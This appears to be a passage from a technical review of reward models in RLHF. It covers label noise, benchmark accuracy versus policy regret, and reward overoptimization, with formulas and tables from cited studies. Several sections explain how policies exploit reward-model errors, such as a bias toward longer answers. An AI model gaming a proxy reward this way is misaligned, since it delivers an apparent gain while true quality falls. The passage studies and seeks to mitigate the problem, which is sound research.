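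All eight judges were more accurate on general preferences than on general correctness, even though preferences should depend more on taste. This may be partly because Yasunaga and colleagues dropped comparisons on which annotators split three ways or mostly saw a tie. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that reward models are most accurate on the most objective questions.

Frick and colleagues' benchmark contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Athene-RM-70B, the best conventional reward model on these votes, matched 66.6% of them. Each pair has only one vote, so we can't tell how close this is to the highest possible accuracy. On answers checked for correctness, the same model scored 79% on mathematics, 77% on general knowledge, 68% on programming, 62% on instruction following and 59% on graduate-level science. Accuracy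 varied by 20 points across these categories even though every label had an objective basis.

One baseline in that benchmark always picks the longer answer. It scored 31% on programming, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. A reward model that had learned to favour longer code, as NVIDIA's code model apparently had, would be at a clear disadvantage on these pairs.

PRIMEAPE has separate human judgements of relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality in seven languages. One annotator labelled each pair and another person reviewed at least some of the work, so Mikhailov and colleagues can't measure agreement. Ties made up 94.6% of the safety labels and 72.4% of the truthfulness labels, but only 13.8% of the labels for overall quality. Language model judges declared ties much less often. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the labels, only slightly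 more than the 66.0% it would have matched by always giving the most common one. A judge scores low on safety here mostly because it picks a winner between two harmless answers instead of calling them equal, which has little to do with whether people disagree about safety.

### From benchmark scores to policies

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is. For best-of-n sampling, a version of the Tulu 3 8B language model generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average scores on these tasks. Factuality was the most predictive domain overall, and the mathematics domain was particularly predictive of results in mathematics and programming.

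This is good evidence that accuracy matters for mild optimization. It doesn't extend to strong optimization, because choosing among 16 answers moves the output only a short way from the starting policy. The correlation may also be weaker for open-ended chat, because most of the seven benchmarks have checkable answers.

The PPO results were different. The researchers trained the same Tulu policy against 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine benchmarks, which was 54.1 before training. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tasks, so they are comparable only with one another.

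| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with training prompts like the policy's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu and deliberately trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with training prompts unlike the policy's | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

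Among the nine well-matched reward models, accuracy made almost no difference to policy scores. The least accurate model produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the most accurate produced one that scored 59.8. Only very poor reward models clearly hurt policy performance.

The Llama reward models had the highest accuracy and did best in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy under PPO, with the most accurate raising it by 0.4 points. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, so even a fairly small difference in origin seems to matter. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model or its relatives. This preference could pull a policy in an unhelpful direction, but they did not test whether it caused the poor results.

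The plateau doesn't show that the nine reward models were equally resistant to overoptimization. For each one, the researchers reported the policy's best checkpoint across several training settings. A less accurate reward model could have made the policy deteriorate sooner without lowering the policy's peak score.

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then trained a policy on each set of labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. They evaluated the policies with 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users instead of benchmarks. Among these nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce slightly worse policies. All nine had done well on RewardBench, so differences between their scores may have meant little.

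Accuracy on human votes was a better predictor, especially in each reward model's weakest categories, where the correlation with the policies' ratings reached 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the researchers compared many possible predictors, so the true correlation is probably below 0.80. DPO also trained each policy on a fixed set of answers, so the policies had less opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors than they would have had with PPO.

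## Flipping labels on purpose: effects on accuracy, confidence and policy regret

Real categories such as code and poetry differ in annotator agreement, but also in the answers people compare, how well the starting model handles the task, and who does the annotating. To isolate label noise, researchers take one dataset, swap the winner and the loser in a random share of its pairs, and train a reward model on the result. These flips reduce accuracy less than one might expect. They have a larger effect on the size of the reward margins, which accuracy does not measure but reinforcement learning uses.

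### Accuracy with 30% of labels flipped

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the machine-labelled UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and the safety-focused PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained reward models from four starting models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped.

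| Training data | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues are too generous in concluding that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are flipped, because even random guessing keeps much of a reward model's peak accuracy. If a model peaks at 70% accuracy, guessing would be right 50% of the time, which is 71% of the peak. For that model, keeping 95.4% of the peak would mean 67% accuracy, a small loss, but keeping 78.9% would mean 55%, with most of what it had learned gone.

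The worst result comes from Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's data. Its chat version did much better, perhaps because its developers had already tuned it on part of that dataset. Anthropic's labels may also have been noisy before any were flipped. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than a quarter of them are wrong. If exactly a quarter were wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random would leave 40% wrong, since some flips would correct existing mistakes.

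Shen and colleagues also found that as they flipped more labels, the probability each reward model gave to the right answer in RewardBench's pairs moved towards 0.5. This happened fastest for the models trained on Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena votes. But the Arena models kept 92% to 95% of their accuracy, so a reward model can lose much of its confidence and still order most pairs correctly.

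Lower confidence also made the probabilities more realistic. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 90% sure of answers that win 70% of the time has a gap of 0.20. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, this error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. The original model was probably overconfident, because the flips would have made a well-calibrated model underconfident and raised its error. A model that gives every answer a 50% chance can achieve an error of zero, so a low error doesn't show that a reward model is good.

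There is little evidence on how flipping labels affects each category. RewardBench's Chat and Safety scores held up until Shen and colleagues had flipped about 40% of the labels. Most of their models did too poorly on Chat Hard and Reasoning, even before any labels were flipped, to show the effect of flipping.

### Why the order survives but the margin shrinks

Suppose that a share $p$ of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and that someone then flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$. A now wins with probability

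$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

Flipping labels at rate $\varepsilon$ multiplies the gap between A's share and 50% by $1-2\varepsilon$. This factor is positive for any flip rate below 50%, so an answer that was ahead stays ahead. But at a 30% flip rate the factor is 0.4, which turns an 88–12 split into about 65–35.

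The best-fitting reward margin between two answers is $\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$, where $p'$ is the share of labels that favor the better answer after flipping. A true margin of 2 falls to about 1.42 with 10% flips and 0.63 with 30%. Larger margins shrink proportionally more. At 30% flips, a margin of 4 falls to 0.81, and even a unanimous preference gives a margin of only $\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}$, or 0.85. A reward model trained on such labels can still learn which answer is better, but it loses most of the information about how much better.

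Other kinds of noise preserve more of the difference between large and small margins. Im and Li also study uncertain annotators, who choose A with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the true margin and $\omega$ measures their uncertainty. This divides every margin by $\omega$. If a margin of 2 falls to 0.63, a margin of 4 falls to 1.26 and remains twice as large.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. This is true for best-of-n sampling, but in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty the size of the reward gap between answers also matters, so a gap of 2 points affects the policy more than a gap of 0.63.

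Accuracy can fall even when flips preserve the order of preferences, because a reward model has to estimate each preference from a limited number of labels, and flips weaken the preference without making the estimate more precise. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, keeping the same ratio of signal to error takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. This steep rise fits Shen and colleagues' finding that performance holds up fairly well at first and then deteriorates.

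Im and Li derive a similar rule for DPO and related methods. They assume that prompts fall into two groups with opposite preferred answers, and that the language model's internal representations of each group cluster around a different direction. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, error on new prompts stays close to zero until the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is within a small margin of 50%. This margin shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of labels. With looser clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

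Equal noise in two categories can do unequal damage, depending on how well the starting model already separates good answers from bad ones. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on statements about an AI system's own wishes, its accuracy held up to higher flip rates on statements about making acausal trades than on statements about removing safety precautions. The distance between the average representations of the two label groups was 18.3 in the acausal trade dataset and 5.1 in the safety dataset. On the safety statements, the distance was 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 for a smaller model, and the instruction-tuned version was also more robust to flips.

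### When some categories are noisier than others

Developers usually train one policy on all categories with one KL penalty. Suppose the better of two answers has a true margin of 2 in every category, the policy initially writes each answer equally often, and the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{\text{margin}/\lambda}$. If each category has enough labels for the reward model to learn its margins exactly, the results are as follows.

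| Labels flipped in the category | Reward margin | Odds multiplied by | Better answer's share after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 55 | 98% |
| 10% | 1.42 | 17 | 94% |
| 20% | 0.99 | 7.2 | 88% |
| 30% | 0.63 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 40% | 0.31 | 1.8 | 65% |

The reward model orders every pair correctly in all five categories, but the policy improves much less where the labels are noisier. It is under-optimized in those categories. Lowering $\lambda$ to about 0.16 would make optimization in the category with 30% flips as strong as it was with clean labels before the change. In the clean category, the same change would multiply the odds by about 330,000 and amplify any reward model error just as much.

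With limited data, label noise also has an opposite effect. Flips shrink the part of the score that reflects quality, but the random errors from having too few labels stay roughly the same size. Gao and colleagues model a proxy as quality plus independent noise. Suppose quality has a variance of 4 and noise a variance of 1, so that 80% of any apparent gain is real. If flipping 30% of labels scales quality down by the same factor as it scales a margin of 2, the variance of quality falls to about 0.4, and only 28% of the apparent gain is real. The policy moves less in a category with noisy labels, but a larger share of its movement follows errors. Which effect matters more depends on the penalty and the number of labels, neither of which the agreement rate measures.

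Small margins also slow training down. Razin and colleagues use reward variance to measure how well a reward model separates a policy's answers. This variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers the policy might write. If the policy has two equally likely answers, a margin of 2 gives a variance of 1, and a margin of 0.63 gives a variance of 0.1. They prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a tenfold drop in variance slightly more than doubles it. It uses the average variance over all training prompts, so it doesn't give a separate minimum for each category.

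They tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against six reward models. One was the gold reward with its scores squeezed together, so it ordered every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Training against it raised the gold reward more slowly than training against much less accurate models, including one that ordered just 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly a product of the design, since there were only six reward models and one was built to be accurate and slow. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the gold reward levelled off sooner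 under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

Razin and colleagues rescaled all their reward models to a common overall scale before training. Such rescaling would undo shrinkage that was the same in every category but leave the differences between categories in place.

Some algorithms rescale rewards separately for each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers score 2 and the others 0, their normalized scores are +1 and −1. If the good answers score only 0.63, the normalized scores are still +1 and −1, so normalization removes the shrinkage. The same division enlarges small random errors on prompts where the reward model scores the answers almost equally. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy automatic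 checkers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever a checker accepts, including wrong answers. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so noisier categories would again get a weaker training signal.

### Ten reward models and their policies

Shen and colleagues studied only the reward model, while Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, also studied the policy. They combined eight public datasets into about 105,000 training pairs and built ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 pairings. They measured accuracy as how often a proxy ranks RewardBench's answers in the same order as the gold model, so inconsistent human labels don't limit the accuracy a proxy can reach.

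For each pairing, the researchers optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with the same settings. They measured regret by the normalized drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{G(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - G(\pi_0)}{G(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - G(\pi_0)},$$

where $G$ is a policy's average gold reward and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy has a gold reward of 1, and optimization raises it to 3 against the gold model but only to 2.5 against the proxy. The ratio is then 0.75, and the policy has forgone a quarter of the possible gain. A ratio of 0 means no gain, and a negative ratio means that optimization made the policy worse. Despite its name, a higher ratio is better. When Wen and colleagues write that accuracy is positively related to regret, they mean that more accurate proxies go with higher ratios and so with less regret.

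The ratio compares policies after equal training, not at equal distances from the starting policy, so a proxy with small margins could look poor partly because it moved the policy less.

Wen and colleagues optimized with best-of-n, sampling 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts (a KL divergence of about 6.2), and with PPO, setting the KL penalty to zero. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the ratio, which is 1 when the two rankings match exactly, was 0.753 under best-of-n and 0.610 under PPO. Accuracy was useful for ranking the proxies but not for picking the best one. The most accurate proxy's mean reciprocal rank, which would have been 1 if it had always produced the best policy, was 0.63 under best-of-n and 0.52 under PPO.

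The PPO figure is also unstable. When Wen and colleagues separately tested different KL penalties on the same reward models, the correlation was 0.484 with the penalty again at zero, 0.669 at 0.05 and 0.627 at 0.10. They suggest that a moderate penalty keeps optimization closer to the starting policy and makes it more predictable. Since two results for apparently the same setting differ by 0.13, a difference of that size between PPO correlations is weak evidence of a real effect.

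Setting the penalty to zero also removes most of the effect of shrunken margins, because without a penalty, multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which policy is best. This may partly explain why calibration error hardly predicted the ratio in this experiment, with correlations of 0.17 under best-of-n and 0.06 under PPO.

### Regret by category

Wen and colleagues then split the prompts into five categories and correlated accuracy in each category with the ratio in every category. For each category's ratio, the table gives the correlation with accuracy in the same category and the highest correlation with accuracy in any other category.

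| Category in which regret is measured | Best-of-n, same category | Best-of-n, best other category | PPO, same category | PPO, best other category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.529 | 0.682 (Chat Hard) | 0.349 | 0.611 (Safety) |
| Chat Hard | 0.682 | 0.655 (Safety) | 0.484 | 0.576 (Safety) |
| Code | 0.717 | 0.646 (Safety) | 0.527 | 0.459 (Safety) |
| Mathematics | 0.610 | 0.343 (Chat Hard) | 0.145 | 0.313 (Safety) |
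| Safety | 0.687 | 0.705 (Chat Hard) | 0.533 | 0.521 (Chat Hard) |

They conclude that under best-of-n, accuracy in a category tracks regret in that category more closely than regret in other categories, but that this isn't true under PPO. The mean correlations support this conclusion. Under best-of-n, the mean is 0.65 within a category and 0.52 across categories. Under PPO, the means are 0.41 and 0.38, so a reward model's accuracy in the same category predicts regret hardly better than its accuracy in a different one.

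Under best-of-n, accuracy in the same category is the best predictor for only three of the five categories, and for Chat it is the worst. Under PPO, it is still the best predictor for Code and Safety, though by a negligible margin for Safety. "Not present" is a fair description of the PPO results for mathematics but too strong for code.

The strength of the link between accuracy and regret doesn't match how much people are likely to agree in each category. Mathematics should produce more agreement than almost any other task, yet accuracy on it barely predicts regret under PPO. Code also has checkable answers, but it shows one of the strongest links. This comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues didn't measure human agreement.

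They suggest that different types of prompt influence one another under PPO. This is plausible because PPO changes one set of parameters for all prompts, so a reward model's mistakes about chat could alter how the policy writes proofs. Best-of-n chooses each answer separately, so this spillover cannot occur.

RewardBench's mathematics pairs are another possible cause, because they set human solutions against a model's wrong ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words) and machine-written ones 407. They tested 14 public reward models on mathematics, using the correctness of the selected solution as the true reward. Accuracy on pairs like RewardBench's explained at most about 3% of the variation in how badly the reward models overoptimized.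 When they had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions and took the wrong answers from various models, accuracy explained 60% to 82%. With three right and three wrong answers per problem, all from varied models, it explained 84% to 94%.

However, poor test pairs can't fully explain Wen and colleagues' result. They used the same mathematics pairs for both methods, and the correlation under best-of-n was 0.610.

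PPO and best-of-n also seem to need reward models that are accurate on different answers. When Wen and colleagues built new test sets from answers of known gold rank, PPO results correlated best with accuracy at telling top answers from middling ones. For best-of-n, telling middling answers from poor ones mattered more. They reason that PPO optimizes the policy harder, so the policy spends more of its training among answers that the gold model rates highly. As they replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases, the correlation between accuracy and results kept falling under PPO but changed less under best-of-n. Accuracy on a benchmark's mathematics category may therefore predict little about a policy trained on other mathematics problems.

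### Equal accuracy, different overoptimization

If a proxy were simply gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, accuracy would determine how much of an apparent gain is real. Wen and colleagues worked out this relationship numerically, but it also has a short formula. With an accuracy of $A$, the real share of the gain is

$$\cos^2(\pi A).$$

Optimizing against a reward model with 75% accuracy would produce half of the gain it predicts, and optimizing against one with 90% accuracy would produce 90%. Two equally accurate reward models would be equally safe to optimize against.

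Their reward models didn't all behave this way. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell, even under strong best-of-n optimization. When 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first comparison. Independent noise can't produce a decline, so some of the errors must have had a pattern that optimization could exploit. Part of that pattern may come from the gold model, which had itself learned from flipped labels.

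Besides flipping labels, Wen and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and others on different amounts of data. Accuracy predicted regret much less well for the models trained on different amounts of data, perhaps because they were all about equally accurate. In a more realistic test, they used public reward models to choose the best of 32 answers and had GPT-4o grade the chosen answers. More accurate reward models tended to earn better grades, but grades could again differ noticeably between models with similar accuracy.

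The main results don't include human judgements of the finished policies. The gold models, proxies and policy all come from the same starting model, and the gold models and proxies also share nearly all their training data. If all ten reward models learned from that data to score long answers higher, a policy that became long-winded would lose no gold reward, and the measured regret would be zero. The 90 pairings also come from only ten reward models, so they amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests.

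### Random flips and real annotators

Researchers still usually simulate human disagreement by flipping labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol and uses it to represent labels that are noisy, subjective or contradictory. These kinds of labels differ from one another, and only careless mistakes come close to random flips.

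People usually find it harder to choose between answers of similar quality. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator's chance of choosing the better answer rises with the difference in quality, from 50% for equal answers towards 100% for very unequal ones. Errors then occur mostly on close pairs, where a wrong choice matters little, and clear pairs keep their large margins. Uniform flips affect close and clear pairs at the same rate, so they probably damage clear pairs more than real annotator errors do.

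Divided tastes also affect a reward model differently from random flips. If a fifth of readers always prefer unrhymed poems, the model should learn a smaller margin for rhyme, but it can keep a large margin for spelling or for staying on the subject. If a fifth of all labels are random mistakes, all of these margins shrink.

Mistakes that depend on the content can do much more harm than random ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a model in which the chance of a flip depends on the prompt and on how the two answers differ. Suppose that in a quarter of a category's pairs the worse answer is much longer and 60% of annotators choose it, while everyone judges the other pairs correctly. Only 15% of the labels are wrong, but the reward model would learn to prefer the worse answer in that quarter of the pairs. Flipping 15% of labels at random would not reverse any of the learned preferences.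 Even so, two annotators would agree 88% of the time in the category with the length bias and only 74.5% of the time in the one with random mistakes, so judging risk by agreement would single out the wrong category.

An average error rate can hide the same problem. Im and Li expect their result to hold when each label has its own chance of being wrong, with the average replacing $\varepsilon$. But an average of 20% could mean 5% in four of five equally large categories and 80% in the fifth. A reward model that can tell the categories apart would then learn the fifth category's preferences backwards.

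*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that occur during policy training instead. It considers tasks where a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and defines $J$ as the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the paper's model of GRPO, wrong answers eventually die out if $J$ is positive, with noise only slowing the process, and take over if $J$ is negative. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time, but if the checker sometimes rejects right answers, the share falls in proportion to $1/t$. In experiments with a small language model on Python problems, the outcome reversed at $J = 0$, as predicted.

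Flipping 30% of labels at random gives a $J$ of 0.4, so a policy would still learn the right answers. If a checker made the same mistakes as the annotators on the length-biased pairs, $J$ would be −0.2 on those pairs, and training would favour the wrong answers. Rad and colleagues' checker also errs at random each time it checks an answer, so its errors tend to average out. A trained reward model gives the same answer the same mistaken score every time, so a policy that finds the mistake can keep exploiting it.

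## Overoptimization with and without noisy labels

In experiments, gold reward often rises and then falls as optimization increases, even when the labels contain no noise. Noisy labels make the fall worse, but there is little evidence that policies exploit reward models mainly in the categories where people disagree.

### Overoptimization with clean labels

Gao and colleagues published the first systematic overoptimization curves in 2022. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers without noise. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Even with noiseless labels, gold reward rose and then fell under both best-of-n and PPO.

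Two short formulas fit the curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. Under best-of-n, gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both. If the peak came at a KL divergence of 2, which takes about 19 samples, halving $\beta$ would move it to a divergence of 8, which takes about 8,100. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

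Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could be optimized further against them. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data made no difference.

Disagreement can't explain any of these errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

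Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of gold reward.

### Human labels and simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) compared human labels with two kinds of simulated labels. The first came from a single GPT-4 prompt. The second came from a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label and optimized a 7-billion-parameter policy against those reward models. They measured quality by how often the policy's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model.

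The second column below shows how often a label contradicts the majority of three others from the same source. The last column shows how often human judges preferred the PPO policy's answers, compared with 44% for the starting policy.

| Source of labels | Contradicts the majority | Overoptimization | Human-judged win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 35% | Yes | 55% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flipped | 43% | Yes | 43% |
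| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No | 50% |

Dubois and colleagues suggest that variability in human labels causes part of the overoptimization by making the reward model worse. When they varied the design of the simulated annotators, overoptimization was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the label flips, and it also seemed to occur with label flips alone.

However, in the test for overoptimization, humans judged the policies trained on human labels and GPT-4 judged those trained on GPT-4 labels, so the judge changed along with the labels. If GPT-4 overrated responses with some feature, the reward model would learn to do the same, the policy would exploit this, and GPT-4 would rate the result as an improvement. The absence of a decline under GPT-4 labels therefore shows only that GPT-4 kept rating the policy's responses well.

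The human verdicts in the last column avoid this problem. The policy trained on GPT-4's labels did five points worse than the one trained on human labels, even though GPT-4 was far more consistent. That gap is only about two standard errors, but it is at least a reason to be wary of choosing labels by their consistency. Between the two machine sources, the more consistent one did seven points better. Noise probably contributed to that gap, although the pool also included different models, whose preferences may have been further from people's.

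### Clean labels against flipped ones

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues used a fixed gold model with 7 billion parameters as the judge. They had it label answers to 46,000 prompts, then trained small proxy reward models on these labels, either clean or with 25% flipped. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, using PPO and best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples.

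They chose 25% because human annotators often disagree on about 25% of pairs. But two annotators who each mislabel 25% of pairs agree only 62.5% of the time, near the bottom of the 60% to 75% range that Coste and colleagues give for human annotators. Two annotators who disagree on 25% of pairs would each have an error rate of only about 15%.

Their remedy was to train five reward models on the same labels and combine the scores. Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so averaging picks the first answer even though its lead comes from a single model. The lowest scores are 1 and 1.5, so using the lowest score picks the second answer. A third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the first answer drops to 0 and the second stays at 1.5.

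Under best-of-n, ensembles improved final gold reward over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The larger improvement suggests that strong optimization hurt single models more when they were trained on noisy labels. Averaging prevented overoptimization with clean labels but not when a quarter of the labels were flipped. The two more cautious methods prevented it in both cases.

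PPO was harder to control. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and this noticeably reduced performance. The cautious ensembles needed a penalty of only 0.01.

The five models also disagreed with one another much more when their training labels were noisy. They differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of the last layer, so some of the errors from flipped labels must depend on these differences and can be detected by comparing the models. If the labels consistently favoured long answers, all five models would learn this preference, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

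Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, varied both the amount of training data and the label noise. They trained proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped, and repeated each run with four random seeds. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Gold reward sometimes peaked and then fell even without label noise. This pattern was more pronounced with flipped labels or with less data.

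In some runs, gold reward fell from the start, so choosing an answer at random worked better than choosing one with the proxy. In others, it stagnated or dipped before rising at large $n$. Noise made overoptimization more likely to appear but didn't determine the shape of the curve. The proxies had only 44 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

Aouad and colleagues tested larger models in September 2026. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the noisy version, they drew each label at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Two annotators with this much noise would agree on 55% to 66% of pairs. These errors fall mostly on pairs with similar gold scores, unlike uniform flips.

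The peak gold reward under best-of-n grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, both with and without label noise. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. Such growth slows quickly, so half of the increase in the peak between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000.

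They also derive a theoretical limit on the gain in true reward,

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the labels no longer contain enough information to support further gains. Developers should therefore allow more optimization as they collect more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount.

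In the paper's idealized procedure, the limit is the same with and without noise because annotators compare each answer with many others, so their random errors average out. In the experiment, each answer appeared in only one comparison, and the researchers suspect that the noisy version needed more data before the pattern became clear. Random noise therefore seems to have much the same effect as a shortage of labels, which also fits Khalaf and colleagues' results. However, the noisy curves could fit well without reaching the same height, and a formula for the peak doesn't describe how far gold reward falls afterwards.

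### Why selection favours errors

A simple example shows how best-of-n selects worse responses when the reward model is less accurate. Suppose a policy answers arithmetic questions and writes birthday poems. In both categories, true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for arithmetic and 1.5 for poems.

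The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. For arithmetic, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}$, or 1.12, so the highest of 16 is on average 1.97 points above the mean. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for independent noise, $1/(1+0.5^2)$, or 80%, of that gain is real.

| | Arithmetic | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.5 | 1.5 |
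| Share of pairs in the right order | 85% | 69% |
| Gain in the reward model's score | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Gain in true reward | 1.58 | 0.98 |

The poems improved less, even though their reward model scores rose more. More than two thirds of that rise came from scoring errors that happened to favor them.

This is the strongest argument for the idea that low agreement leads to exploitation. If disagreement about poems made the reward model's errors larger, selection would favour errors more in that category. But a shortage of labels could have the same effect. With equal agreement in both categories, the poem error would also be three times as large if the developers had a ninth as many labels for poems.

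True reward keeps rising with more samples in both categories, as it always does with independent normal errors. With 1,000 samples instead of 16, the true gains would be 2.90 for arithmetic and 1.80 for poems.

### Why true reward falls

True reward can fall with more optimization if a few errors are very large. Suppose a reward model scores every answer perfectly, except that a random 1% of answers get ten extra points. It orders about 99% of pairs correctly. Best-of-16 raises true reward by 1.51 points, but best-of-100 raises it by only 1.09. Among 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the bonus, and such an answer is then selected whatever its quality.

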